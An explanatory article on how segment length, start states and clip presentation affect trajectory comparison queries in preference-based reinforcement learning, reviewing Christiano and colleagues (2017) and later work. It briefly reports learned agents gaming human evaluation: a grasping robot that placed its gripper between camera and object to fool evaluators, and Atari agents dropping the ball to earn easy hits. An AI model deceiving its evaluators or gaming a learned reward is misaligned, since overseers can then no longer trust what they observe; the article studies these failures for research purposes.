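# Segment length and clip design in trajectory comparison queries

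## What a trajectory comparison query is

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an artificial agent from choices between examples of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. Few people could put into numbers what it means to clear a table well, but most could watch two robots try and point to the better attempt. In a trajectory comparison query, a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. A program then infers a reward function from many such choices.

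Whoever sets up the query has to decide how long the recordings run, where they begin and how they appear on screen. Those decisions affect what the viewer can judge and what the program can infer from the answer.

At each step of a task, an agent is in some state (such as the angles of its joints or the picture on a game screen) and takes an action. The full sequence of states and actions in one episode, a single run of the task, is a trajectory. A stretch of consecutive steps cut from a trajectory is a segment, and the video of a segment is a clip. The labeller is whoever answers the query. Often the labeller is simulated by a program that works out its answer from a reward function the experimenters already have. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that the trouble of collecting answers from people may explain why so many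 studies use simulated labellers.

### The learning loop

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the training loop that much later work copies, and were the first to use short clips on a large scale. The agent starts with a nearly random policy, or rule for choosing actions. As it acts, the system stores its trajectories. A second process cuts segments from them and sends pairs to the labeller, who picks one segment from each pair. A third process adjusts the reward function, usually a neural network, to predict the picks collected so far. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its changing behaviour supplies new segments to compare. Labelling has to continue during training because a better agent reaches states that no earlier clip showed.

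One variant, *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), drops the reward function and adjusts the policy directly from the answers, but the labeller's job is the same.

### From an answer to a reward function

To fit a reward function to a pile of picks, the program needs a preference model: a formula for how likely a labeller is to prefer one segment to another, given some set of rewards. The standard model starts from the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected within a segment:

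$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the segment, $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for the state and action at step $t$, and $\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2$ means that the labeller prefers segment 1. The second formula is the logistic function of the difference in partial returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, while a lead of 1, 2 or 3 for segment 1 gives 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95, respectively. The reward units have no meaning of their own, since doubling every reward describes a labeller with the same preferences who answers more consistently.

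Fitting then means finding the rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The usual way is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answered queries:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) \,\right]$$

The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records the labeller's answer as (1, 0) for segment 1, (0, 1) for segment 2, or (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Suppose the current reward function gives segment 1 a partial return of 4 and segment 2 a partial return of 3. The query adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller picked segment 1 and 1.31 if they picked segment 2, so training changes the rewards more in the second case. A tie adds the least loss when the two partial returns are equal, so training on ties moves them closer together.

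This model assumes that nothing outside the segment counts and that the timing of events within it doesn't matter, since a sum is the same in any order. Kaufmann and colleagues warn, however, that people may give more weight to the opening and closing moments of a video. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) reject the partial return as an account of what people judge. They propose regret instead, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best possible ones. Assmus and colleagues report that most of the literature still assumes the partial return.

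### Credit assignment

The labeller judges whole segments, but the agent usually trains on a reward for each step, so the program has to work out which steps led the labeller to prefer a segment. This is credit assignment, which *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) describes as determining which parts of a behaviour contributed most to a preference.

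A labeller compares two clips of a robot clearing a table. In clip A, the robot puts a plate in the rack at step 6 and knocks over a glass at step 19. In clip B, it stands still, which is worth nothing. The labeller values the plate at +3 and the glass at −1, and so picks clip A. The program can fit this answer with rewards of +3 for the plate and −1 for the glass, but +1 and +1 fit equally well, and so do 0 and +2, even though an agent trained on that last pair would knock over glasses. Each pair adds up to 2, so each predicts the labeller's choice with probability 0.88 and produces the same loss. The label only provides information about how the sum of the step rewards in clip A compares with the sum in clip B.

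More labels help if they compare clips that show one event without the other. If a labeler prefers a clip of the robot standing still to a clip that shows only the falling glass, a positive reward for the falling glass no longer fits the labels. Shorter segments are more likely to show the events separately. If the plate and the glass appear together in every segment, no number of labels can determine the reward for each.

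*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with five-step segments and places the harm in the next stage, when the agent is trained. That training uses the program's step values one at a time, but the labels were used only to fit their sums. The paper's remedy is to train the agent on whole segments as well.

### What the designer of a query chooses

Segment length gets most of the attention, but the other settings can change what a given length is useful for.

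- How many steps does each segment have? Steps and seconds are different things: the 1.5-second robot clips of Christiano and colleagues covered anything from 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task.
- Do the two segments start in the same state? If they do, differences between them come from what happened afterwards. Several methods require a shared start, and Assmus and colleagues point out that some environments make one impossible.
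- Do they last equally long? Knox and colleagues assume so, as is common. Once durations differ, a constant reward or penalty per step no longer cancels out of the comparison. At −1 per step, the longer segment starts behind.
- How fast does the video play, do the clips run side by side or one after the other, and what does the camera take in? The 2017 instructions for a pendulum task warned labellers that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen. The same team removed a penalty for large torques from its robot tasks, because a viewer cannot see a torque.
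- Which answers can the labeller give? Many interfaces offer "tie" and "can't tell" besides the two clips. A tie usually enters the data as half a vote each way, while the 2017 system left "can't tell" answers out altogether. A labeller without either option has to guess, and the guess then counts as a real preference.
- What do the instructions say? They can tell the labeller which events matter most, and whether to think about what came before the clip or might come after it. The 2017 labellers were to decide only on events they actually saw.

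### Three ways to count the cost

Whether short segments look efficient depends on how the amount of feedback is measured. Queries are the easiest thing to count. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning several objectives at once, tests segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps with 300 queries per teacher. The query count is the same at each length, but the comparisons contain 30,000 steps with 50-step segments and 600 with single steps. If longer segments do better in such a test, the reason may simply be the extra footage.

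Counting frames removes that advantage. Taranovic and colleagues do roughly this in their length test with a simulated labeller, sampling 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments and 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments, for a total of 1.28 million steps at each length.

Suppose the viewing budget, the total footage labellers can watch, is 600 frames, with one frame per step. Comparing two 25-step clips uses 50 frames, so the budget allows 12 comparisons. With 100-step clips, each comparison uses 200 frames and the budget allows 3. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that an answer with two options carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. The short clips can therefore yield up to 12 bits and the long ones up to 3. Assmus and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for working with short segments.

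Twelve bits is the maximum, and the actual amount may be much lower. If the program could already predict an answer with probability 0.88, that answer carries about half a bit at most. An answer the person picks at random carries nothing. If 25 steps are too few to show a meaningful difference, the program may well learn less from 12 short comparisons than from 3 long ones. A third answer option raises the maximum slightly, to 1.58 bits per answer if all three answers are equally likely. Some evidence supports keeping ties. In simulations reported in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), with 100 simulated reward functions, using the "about equal" answers instead of discarding them improved learning in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the other.

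Short clips have a smaller advantage when measured against labellers' time, which is what labellers give up and charge for. However short the clips are, labellers need time to get oriented and answer each comparison. If, for illustration, this adds three seconds per comparison and the two clips play side by side at 15 frames per second, the 12 short comparisons take 56 seconds and the 3 long ones take 29. The ceilings are then 0.21 and 0.10 bits per second, so a fourfold advantage per frame becomes a twofold advantage per second. A longer pause per query would shrink it further.

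*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured real response times, though for judging words rather than clips. People needed an estimated 4.4 seconds to mark a word as positive or negative, 6.5 seconds to pick one word out of four and mark it, and 17.3 seconds to rank four words. With simulated annotators based on human ratings, the program reached 75% accuracy after 1,310 markings, 468 picks or 191 rankings. Ranking needed by far the fewest queries, but picking would take slightly less time in total, at about 51 minutes compared with 55 for ranking and 95 for plain marking. Clips may not behave like words, but the best segment length could also depend on whether queries or time are counted.

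### Too short and too long

If the table-clearing clip ends at step 18, the labeller sees a plate go into the rack and an arm moving towards a glass. If it starts at step 20, the labeller sees a glass on its side but not how it got there. Short clips can leave out causes and consequences, which the labeller then guesses at or ignores. Taranovic and colleagues think one-step segments provide too little context for reliable judgements. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that short clips also mean more interruptions. They consider the length so hard to choose that labellers might do better to set it themselves and change it as they go.

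Long clips demand more of the labeller, who has to watch both recordings closely and remember them while deciding. This is unworkable for hours of driving, for example, and tired labellers give less reliable answers. Even with an attentive labeller, one answer covers many more steps, which makes it harder to tell which step mattered. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) still compare whole trajectories in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, because they do not trust the partial-return model to imitate human answers about short segments. They suspect that poor credit assignment causes the noise in their results.

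Their labeller was simulated, and experiments of that kind can test only part of this trade-off. A program that adds up rewards does so correctly at any segment length, without using the video. Such experiments can show how a long segment makes credit assignment harder, but not whether a person would lose track halfway through or misread a clip that stopped a second too early.

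## One-to-two-second clips: Christiano and colleagues, 2017

Christiano and colleagues did put clips in front of people. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they hired contractors who did not know the algorithm, described each task to them in a sentence or two, and had them compare pairs of clips lasting between one and two seconds. Eight of the tasks came from simulated robotics. One was Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move to the right. Every robot clip lasted 1.5 seconds. The other seven tasks were Atari games, where a clip covered 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. (For two of the robots the team ran short of time, and one of the authors did the labelling.)

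Each robot learned from 700 human answers and each Atari agent from 5,500. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query, so one task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of labelling. The two clips in a pair presumably ran side by side, since the instructions mention a left clip and a right clip, and playing the clips in 5,500 Atari queries one after the other would take 5.1 hours, longer than the labelling itself. Side by side, they would take 2.5 hours. Contractors spent the rest of the time working out what had happened and pressing a key.

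The team estimated that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Labelling already cost more than computing, so the time each answer took mattered as well as the number of answers.

Labellers saw the pairs of clips on which three reward networks, trained side by side, disagreed most. The program picked these from a pool of ten times as many pairs as it needed. The team admits that choosing pairs this way, rather than at random, made learning worse in some tasks.

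### Whole trajectories before 2017

The method closely follows earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, who compared whole trajectories. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an agent demonstrated one complete run at a time, and an expert said whether it beat the best run so far. The two tasks were getting a car to the top of a mountain within 1,000 steps and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months. After about 15 rankings, *APRIL* matched a rival method that started from an expert's own demonstration.

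So few answers could be enough because the program only had to find one weight for each of a limited set of situations. It summarized each run as the share of time the agent spent in each situation. The 2017 reward networks for Atari, by contrast, had to learn from raw game images.

The expert in those experiments was also a program. In the cancer task it preferred whichever run ended with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, used much longer runs: 300 steps in a grid world, 3,000 for balancing a pole on a cart and up to 30,000 for riding a bicycle. Simulated users needed about 30, 2 and 15 rankings respectively. A person would have to watch every run, and Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that long demonstrations make ranking mistakes more likely. To halve the viewing, they show one new run at a time, which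 the user must compare from memory with the best earlier one.

Christiano and colleagues also considered the credit assignment problem from the user's side, noting that someone who dislikes a long run usually dislikes only a few fragments of it. They suggested that later work have the program prompt the user to identify the part at fault.

Christiano and colleagues chose to collect many quick answers instead. Their paper exists as a longer preprint and a version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the preprint, they say they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group while using less than ten times as much human time, which would make each comparison more than ten times quicker. In the conference version, they say whole trajectories would need about ten times as much human time per answer. Because programs gave most of the answers in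 the earlier work, these figures can only be estimates of what people would have needed.

### How the team chose the length

According to the preprint, people took a while just to understand the situation in short clips, but for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team tried to pick the shortest clip length for which this linear relationship held. The conference version gives a different account. In early experiments, cutting the clips below one to two seconds did not significantly reduce the time people needed per clip, so shorter clips seemed less efficient per second of human time.

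Both accounts describe a curve that is nearly flat at first and then climbs, with the chosen length at the bend. Neither includes the curve or gives the number of people, tasks or lengths used to produce it. The only published labelling time is 3 to 5 seconds, for clips of the length the team adopted.

The reasoning is sound for clips shorter than the bend. If a half-second clip takes as long to judge as a 1.5-second one and shows less, there is no reason to use it. It is less clear whether clips should be longer than the bend. The team found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. Taken literally, this means that doubling the length makes an answer more valuable, but less than twice as valuable. Suppose a query with 1.5-second clips takes 4 seconds and one with 3-second clips takes 6. The longer clips are the better choice if each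 answer is worth more than 1.5 times as much, which is consistent with the team's finding. If the longer query took 8 seconds, the shorter clips would be better. The choice depends on how much of the 4 seconds is fixed overhead, and the team didn't publish that figure.

The team was choosing a practical setting for a large experiment, so a rule of thumb was enough. Assmus and colleagues later formalized the question, holding the amount of footage constant instead of the labellers' time.

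### Single steps against clips

The one published test of clip length is crude. Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips with single steps, and did so only on the robotics tasks because the Atari reward network takes in several consecutive frames at once. A program supplied the 700 labels for each run, and the results average five runs. Single steps did much worse, and the team concluded that matching the clips' performance would have taken significantly more comparisons. They published the learning curves but no estimate of how many more comparisons.

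The single-step and clip runs each used 700 labelled comparisons, but these covered 1,400 steps in the single-step runs and between 21,000 and 84,000 in the clip runs, depending on the robot. The test therefore supports the claim that longer clips help more per clip. Testing the claim about frames would have required 15 to 60 times as many labels in the single-step runs.

This result is weak evidence about human labellers, because the simulated labeller knows the exact reward for each step, including any part that depends on speed. A person comparing two still pictures of a running robot can't see its speed, so single steps would probably have done even worse with human labels.

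Clips also produce fewer ties than single states. In Atari games with rare rewards, often neither clip in a pair contains any points, so the simulated labeller calls them equal. The team notes that such ties never became a large majority of the data, because each clip covered more than one state.

### The instructions as part of the design

A clip this short leaves out nearly all of its context. The contractors' instructions, printed in full in an appendix to the preprint, deal with much of what is missing.

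The basic rule for labellers was to choose the clip in which better things happen, judging only by events they saw. The rule is necessary because the preference model assumes that each choice depends only on what is in the clips. Suppose a Pong clip ends with the ball on its way past the opponent, and the labeller prefers it because a point is about to be scored. The program then credits that point to the steps before it. If another clip shows the ball going past, the program credits the point again.

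Atari labellers were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level than the other. Without that rule, a labeller might favour any clip from level two because it suggested good play earlier, and the program would then reward whatever the agent was doing when the clip began.

Some clips start just after the agent has lost a life. Labellers were instructed to treat such a clip as average play, neither good nor bad, but to treat a clip that showed the death as definitely bad. Each death then counts against the moment when it happened and not against the seconds afterwards, when the agent could do nothing about it. Labellers were also to treat a clip as bad if it might contain a frame of the agent dying. This is an exception to the rule about judging only what one sees, but at 15 steps per second a death at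 the edge of a clip is easy to miss. The wording for clips that start after a death is ambiguous, because "neither good nor bad" gives the clip a fixed value of zero, while "average" is a standard that rises as the agent improves.

Before labelling a game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. The team warned them that it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Five minutes adds little to several hours of labelling, and playing teaches the labeller rules and goals that the clips are too short to show. The labeller still doesn't know what happened just before a particular clip began.

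A robot's performance can improve and then worsen within a 1.5-second clip. In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a red dot. Labellers were to rate a clip in which the tip was near the dot for a while and far from it for a while as worse than one in which it stayed at a middling distance throughout. A penalty on the squared distance gives the same order. It averages 2 for a clip spent half at distance 0 and half at distance 2, and 1 for a clip spent entirely at distance 1. Without such a rule, each labeller would weigh the good half against the bad half in their own way. Other guides set priorities, such as judging the hopper first on its movement to the right and using its height only to break ties.

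Contractors could also answer "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand them. The team expected plenty of both answers in the pendulum task, but contractors were to prefer a pendulum that was visible and still upright to one that was out of view, which in effect penalises the agent for leaving the picture. In the Atari games, contractors were to answer "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. This produces more usable answers, but some may be guesses.

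Neither version of the paper reports how often people chose these two answers. A count of "can't tell" answers by game would have been the most direct evidence of whether 1.7 seconds was long enough. The preference model does allow for labelling mistakes, by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This caps the predicted probability that the labeller picks the better clip at 95%, however large the predicted difference between the two clips.

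### Scores, endings and camera angles

The team painted a black box over the score in all seven Atari games, and also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. A network that could read the score could work out the reward from it without learning anything about the play. A labeller who could see the score could take a similar shortcut by comparing two totals that mostly reflect what happened before the clips began.

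Early endings also revealed information about the task. In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn from the endings alone to avoid falling. The team removed these endings and instead added a penalty to the underlying reward, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. In Atari, the games still restarted after a death, but the agent no longer received any signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over, so play became one continuous episode. A clip can fall on either side of a death, so labellers needed a rule for those cases.

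Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept this arrangement and found a side effect. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, their agent never learned to surface. Staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies, which outweighed the small penalty for ending a game.

The camera angle also caused problems. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A longer clip from the same angle might well have fooled the evaluators too.

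### Qbert and Enduro

Human labels did nearly as well as simulated ones on most tasks. On the robots, a human label was usually between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, which did better with human labels, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap came from mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and contractors labelling at uneven rates, so that too many labels came from the same stretch of training.

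Qbert, a game in which the player hops around changing the colour of blocks, was the clear failure. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. An agent trained on simulated labels for clips of the same length eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score. So 25-step clips held enough information for a labeller that could count the points exactly. The team suspected that people find short clips of Qbert confusing and hard to evaluate.

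Ibarz and colleagues tried Qbert again with 25-step clips and human labels, and this time the agent did about as well as with simulated labels. But their agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player, which helps a great deal in this game. They also compared the learned rewards with the real score. Over 25 steps, the reward learned from human labels did not reflect fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the reward learned from simulated labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both followed the score well. People apparently missed details in the short clips, but those details did not matter much in the long run. This makes clip length alone a less convincing explanation for the 2017 failure.

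In Enduro, by contrast, human labels worked better than simulated ones. The aim of this driving game is to pass other cars, which an agent acting at random hardly ever manages, so simulated labels gave the 2017 agent very little to learn from. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat one that learned from the game's own score.

A labeller can see a car closing in on another, so this doesn't quite break the rule about judging only what is in the clip. But closing in is only good because of what it leads to. In the published conference reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one reviewer also suspected that people judge by value, or something like it, instead of strictly by reward. That habit helped with exploration in Enduro, but a different learning algorithm could help too. With the one Ibarz and colleagues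 used, simulated labels alone were enough for a score of about 1,600, compared with 0 for the 2017 algorithm.

The same habit can also do harm. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers in the 2018 experiments cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Clip length may have contributed, because a hit takes an instant, while the resulting point can easily come after the clip ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive.

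Every human result in the 2017 paper comes from a single run, while the simulated results average three runs in Atari and five in robotics. The team describes training on learned rewards as less stable than ordinary training, and one contractor who strayed from the labelling schedule was enough to make Hopper's progress irregular. One successful run still proves that a task can be learned, as with Enduro and the backflip that Hopper learned from 900 answers in under an hour, with an author doing the labelling. By OpenAI's account, writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a clumsier flip. The failure on Qbert is much harder to interpret, because confusing clips, careless labelling, bad timing or an unlucky run could explain it. Finding the cause would have required several runs with longer clips and the same labellers, and the team reports none.

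### Clip lengths in later work with human labels

Ibarz and colleagues kept the 25-step clips and did not try any other length. Their contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and followed the 2017 rule of judging only the visible outcome. The paper's calculations assume 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, at the slow end of the 2017 range. At that pace, the full set of 6,800 labels takes nine hours.

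They measured how often people answered incorrectly, which the 2017 team had not reported, and found that 5% to 10% of the human answers were mistakes. Adding errors at those rates to simulated labels barely affected performance in most games, though results in Montezuma's Revenge were poor. Simulated labels can also be too precise. Points in Enduro build up continuously, so two clips that look the same may differ by a single point, and the program still ranks one higher where a person would probably call a tie.

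An independent reproduction of the 2017 system, the code repository *learning from human preferences*, trained an agent to stay level with other cars in Enduro. Collecting the first 500 human answers took about an hour, or roughly 7 seconds per answer. The reproduction added a second window that played the agent's last full episode, so the labeller could see how the agent was behaving overall while answering questions about short clips.

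Some later experiments used clips in the same range. *S-EPOA* (2024) uses 1.5-second clips of 50 steps. *STAIR* (2025) uses clips of about one second for questions about which segment is better, and about two seconds for questions about whether two segments show the same stage of a task. Because the question changed along with the length, the two sets of answers can't show which length works better. In both papers, the authors labelled the clips themselves. They knew the tasks well, so they were less likely than a hired contractor to find a short clip confusing.

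*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study with outside participants, follows the 2017 approach to explaining good and bad behaviour, but its researchers found 50-step clips too short to assess behaviour adequately. They set a limit of 200 steps because much longer clips tend to be harder for reward learning methods. Participants rated individual clips instead of choosing between two, so 200 steps may be too many for side-by-side comparisons, where people have to follow two recordings at once.

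## Pairs that start in different states or stages, or look alike

A labeller may prefer a clip because the agent acted well in it or because the agent started in a good position. Christiano and colleagues mostly paired clips with different starts because they did not want to assume that they could reset the system to any state. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had made that assumption in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), where they defined a query as two short segments that begin in the same state.

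### Two segments from one state

Suppose one clip shows a car rolling the last metre to the top of a hill, and the other shows a car building up speed in the valley below. A labeller may well pick the first because it reaches the top. Under the partial-return model, that choice counts as evidence that the rolling earned more reward, although the car reached the top mostly because it started nearby. If both clips start in the valley at the same speed, any difference between them comes from the actions or from chance. The cars can still end up in different positions, and Knox and colleagues later measured how much start and end states each influence people's choices.

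The labeller that Wilson and colleagues have in mind does not add up rewards. This labeller knows a target policy, meaning the behaviour the agent is supposed to learn, and prefers the segment that looks more like what the target policy would have done from the same start. The model measures the distance between the two states and between the two actions at each step, and sums these distances over the segment. Because the target policy may involve chance, it takes the average over the runs that policy could produce. With $d(\sigma)$ for this expected distance, the probability of preferring segment 1 is

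$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\sigma_2) - d(\sigma_1)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\eta$ is the size of the labeller's random error, which the experiments set to 1. If segment 1 is closer to the target by 1, the labeller picks it with probability 0.84. If it is closer by only 0.1, the probability is 0.54. From the answers, the learner works out which policies the labeller could have in mind, without fitting a reward function at all.

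In this model, a segment gains no advantage from a better starting position, because the labeller compares it with the target's behaviour from that same position. Giving both segments the same start is a safeguard for labellers who don't judge this way.

The method needs what the paper calls a strong simulator, a program that accepts any start state, policy and length and returns a segment. Physics simulators can usually do this. With a real robot, someone has to put the arm, the plate and the glass back where they were, and match the robot's speed if it was moving. Existing recordings are not much help either, since they rarely contain two segments that start in exactly the same state.

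The choice of starting states also matters, because a bad one wastes the query. In one of the four test tasks, the agent has to keep a bicycle upright. From most positions, no rider could stop the bicycle from falling, so a good policy and a bad one look nearly the same. Wilson and colleagues therefore started the bicycle only from positions close to balance.

The other tasks were swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and balancing a pole on a cart. Most segments had 10 steps (the paper gives both 10 and 20 for the cart). Bicycle segments had 300 steps, a few seconds of riding in a task that lasts 30,000 steps. A program with a hand-designed target policy answered every query.

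The learner found the target policy in all four tasks. It needed only 25 queries for the handstand, even with pairs chosen at random. In the car task, however, it needed more than 500 random queries to do as well as it did with 50 selected ones. Many policies make the car behave almost identically, so random pairs tended to look alike.

One of the two selection methods deals with this by drawing two policies that fit the answers so far and running both from a candidate start. It normally poses the query only if the expected distance between the segments is large enough. The threshold is high enough that, if one of the two policies were the labeller's target and chance played no part, the labeller would pick that policy's segment at least 95% of the time. The other method picks the pair that should change the learner's beliefs the most. It did slightly better in every task except the bicycle,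 but took about ten times as long to compute.

The simulated labeller followed the same model that the learner used, so these results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about segment length. The distance is a sum over steps while the random error stays fixed, so longer segments automatically produce more reliable answers. A gap of 0.1 per step adds up to about 1 after 10 steps and about 30 after 300, at which point the simulated labeller is practically never wrong. A person's attention doesn't increase with segment length in this way, and none of the four tasks was run at several lengths.

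### Clips from different stages

Without resets, a designer can still try to pair clips that show the same part of a task. *STAIR* (NeurIPS 2025) covers tasks with stages, such as driving to an object, grasping it and bringing it back. If one clip shows efficient driving and the other a careful grasp, the labeller has to compare two different activities. *STAIR* calls this stage misalignment and argues that such pairs confuse people and that the answers teach the agent little, because at any moment the agent has to choose between ways of driving or between ways of grasping.

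The paper has little evidence from people, with 20 answers per task, all given by its authors. They compared one-second clips of robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. The clips came from policies already trained to do the task well, so they should have differed little in skill. Their answers still tended to favor whichever clip started later, when the task was closer to completion. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the finished result, a door that stays fully open. The pattern suggests that pairs from different stages are sometimes quite easy to answer, but that the answers reflect progress and don't measure how well the arm is moving.

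*STAIR* analyses a simplified task in which the agent takes one action per stage and then moves to the next stage, whichever action it took. If the stage alone decides the labeller's choice between actions from different stages, only comparisons within a stage help the agent choose an action. With 100 stages and five actions in each, fewer than one random pair in a hundred comes from a single stage. Random pairing therefore needs more queries than pairing within stages, by a factor roughly equal to the number of stages.

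The paper also claims a large saving when labellers have no such bias, but the proof seems to contain a counting error. With two stages of two actions each, there are 24 ways to rank the four actions, and 6 of them put both stages in the right internal order. The proof's formula counts only 2, which makes the ranking problem look harder than it is. With the correct count, learning the order within each stage takes the same minimum amount of information whichever pairs the labeller sees. Random pairs may still be less efficient in practice, but the size of the saving in the general case doesn't follow from the proof.

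#### Estimating the stage

Nobody tells the program where one stage ends and the next begins. *STAIR* estimates this from how readily the agent gets from one state to another under its current policy:

$$d(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance of finding the agent in state $y$ at some point after it starts in $x$, with later points counting for less. The distance is zero when $x$ and $y$ are the same state. If starting from $x$ makes $y$ ten times less likely than starting from $y$ itself, the distance is about 2.3. A neural network learns these distances by giving high scores to pairs of states from the same trajectory and low scores to pairs from different ones.

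For two clips, the program averages four such distances: start to start, end to end, and each start to the other clip's end. Two clips that begin and end in similar situations get a low average. The start-to-end distances also favour clips in which the situation changes little, which are more likely to stay within one stage. The network has to keep learning as the agent improves, and results got worse when the team updated it less often. Using a clip's starting time step instead also worked less well, since an unskilled agent may still be reaching for the handle when a skilled one has finished.

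The program then scores each candidate pair by multiplying two factors:

$$\text{score} = (2 - \text{stage distance}) \times (0.1 + \text{disagreement})$$

Alignment and disagreement both run from 0 to 1, and disagreement is how much several reward networks differ in predicting the answer. Alignment affects the score much less than disagreement does, since complete misalignment only halves the score, while disagreement can raise it elevenfold. A completely misaligned pair with maximum disagreement scores 1.1, while a perfectly aligned pair with a disagreement of 0.4 scores 1.0.

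#### Results with simulated and human labels

In all the learning experiments, a simulated labeller judged the pairs by adding up the true reward. The main baseline was PEBBLE, a widely used method that here chose pairs by disagreement alone. On the door-opening task, *STAIR* reached a success rate of 52% with 500 queries, compared with 20% for PEBBLE. The rates were 78% and 29% with 2,000 queries, and 100% and 86% with 5,000. At 500 queries, the standard deviation between runs was about 20 points. *STAIR* also performed best on the six other tasks with stages, and it roughly matched most of the other methods on three walking and running tasks that have no obvious stages.

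A program that adds up rewards can compare a driving clip with a grasping clip as easily as it can compare two grasping clips. The gains must therefore come from more useful answers or some other effect of the selection rule, not from making the questions less confusing for the labeller.

The team did test the effect of wrong answers by flipping 10% of the labels at random. Success at opening a door stayed at almost 100%, but success at sweeping a block into a hole fell from about 91% to 49%. PEBBLE's success rate on the sweeping task was 30% with the same share of wrong labels. Ibarz and colleagues found that people got 5% to 10% of their Atari comparisons wrong, so errors on this scale are realistic. If aligned pairs do reduce human mistakes, that could matter more than any of the simulated results.

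In *STAIR*'s human test, the authors looked at 50 pairs per task, without knowing which method had chosen them, and judged whether both clips showed the same stage. They said yes more often for pairs chosen by *STAIR*, which supports its stage estimate. However, *STAIR* did not measure whether people answered aligned pairs faster or more accurately, and no agent learned from human labels.

### Pairs that look alike

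Two clips from the same stage can be too similar to tell apart. *S-EPOA*, by an overlapping team, measured how often this leads to wrong answers. Its authors watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated running and walking robots and picked the better clip in each, answering 60 queries at each of three differences in return (500, 100 and 10 points in the published version). Their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference got smaller.

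The paper shows these match rates only as bars, without percentages. Percentages would still be imprecise, because with 60 answers a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. It is unclear from the description whether the 60 answers were spread over the four robot tasks. If they were, the margin for each task would be about 25 points.

The reward differences must refer to the full 1,000-step runs from which the clips came, because a step in these tasks earns at most 1 point and two 50-step clips can't differ by 500. If rewards were spread evenly, a difference of 500 over a run would mean 25 points in a clip, and a difference of 10 would mean half a point out of a possible 50, which hardly anyone could see. But rewards aren't spread evenly, so a clip may show the better run at a bad moment. A labeller who then prefers the other clip is counted as wrong despite judging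 the footage correctly. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from clips too short to represent the run. Longer clips would reduce that problem and also make a small difference in speed easier to notice, because the gap in distance travelled keeps growing. The team did not try other lengths.

#### Why disagreement leads to look-alikes

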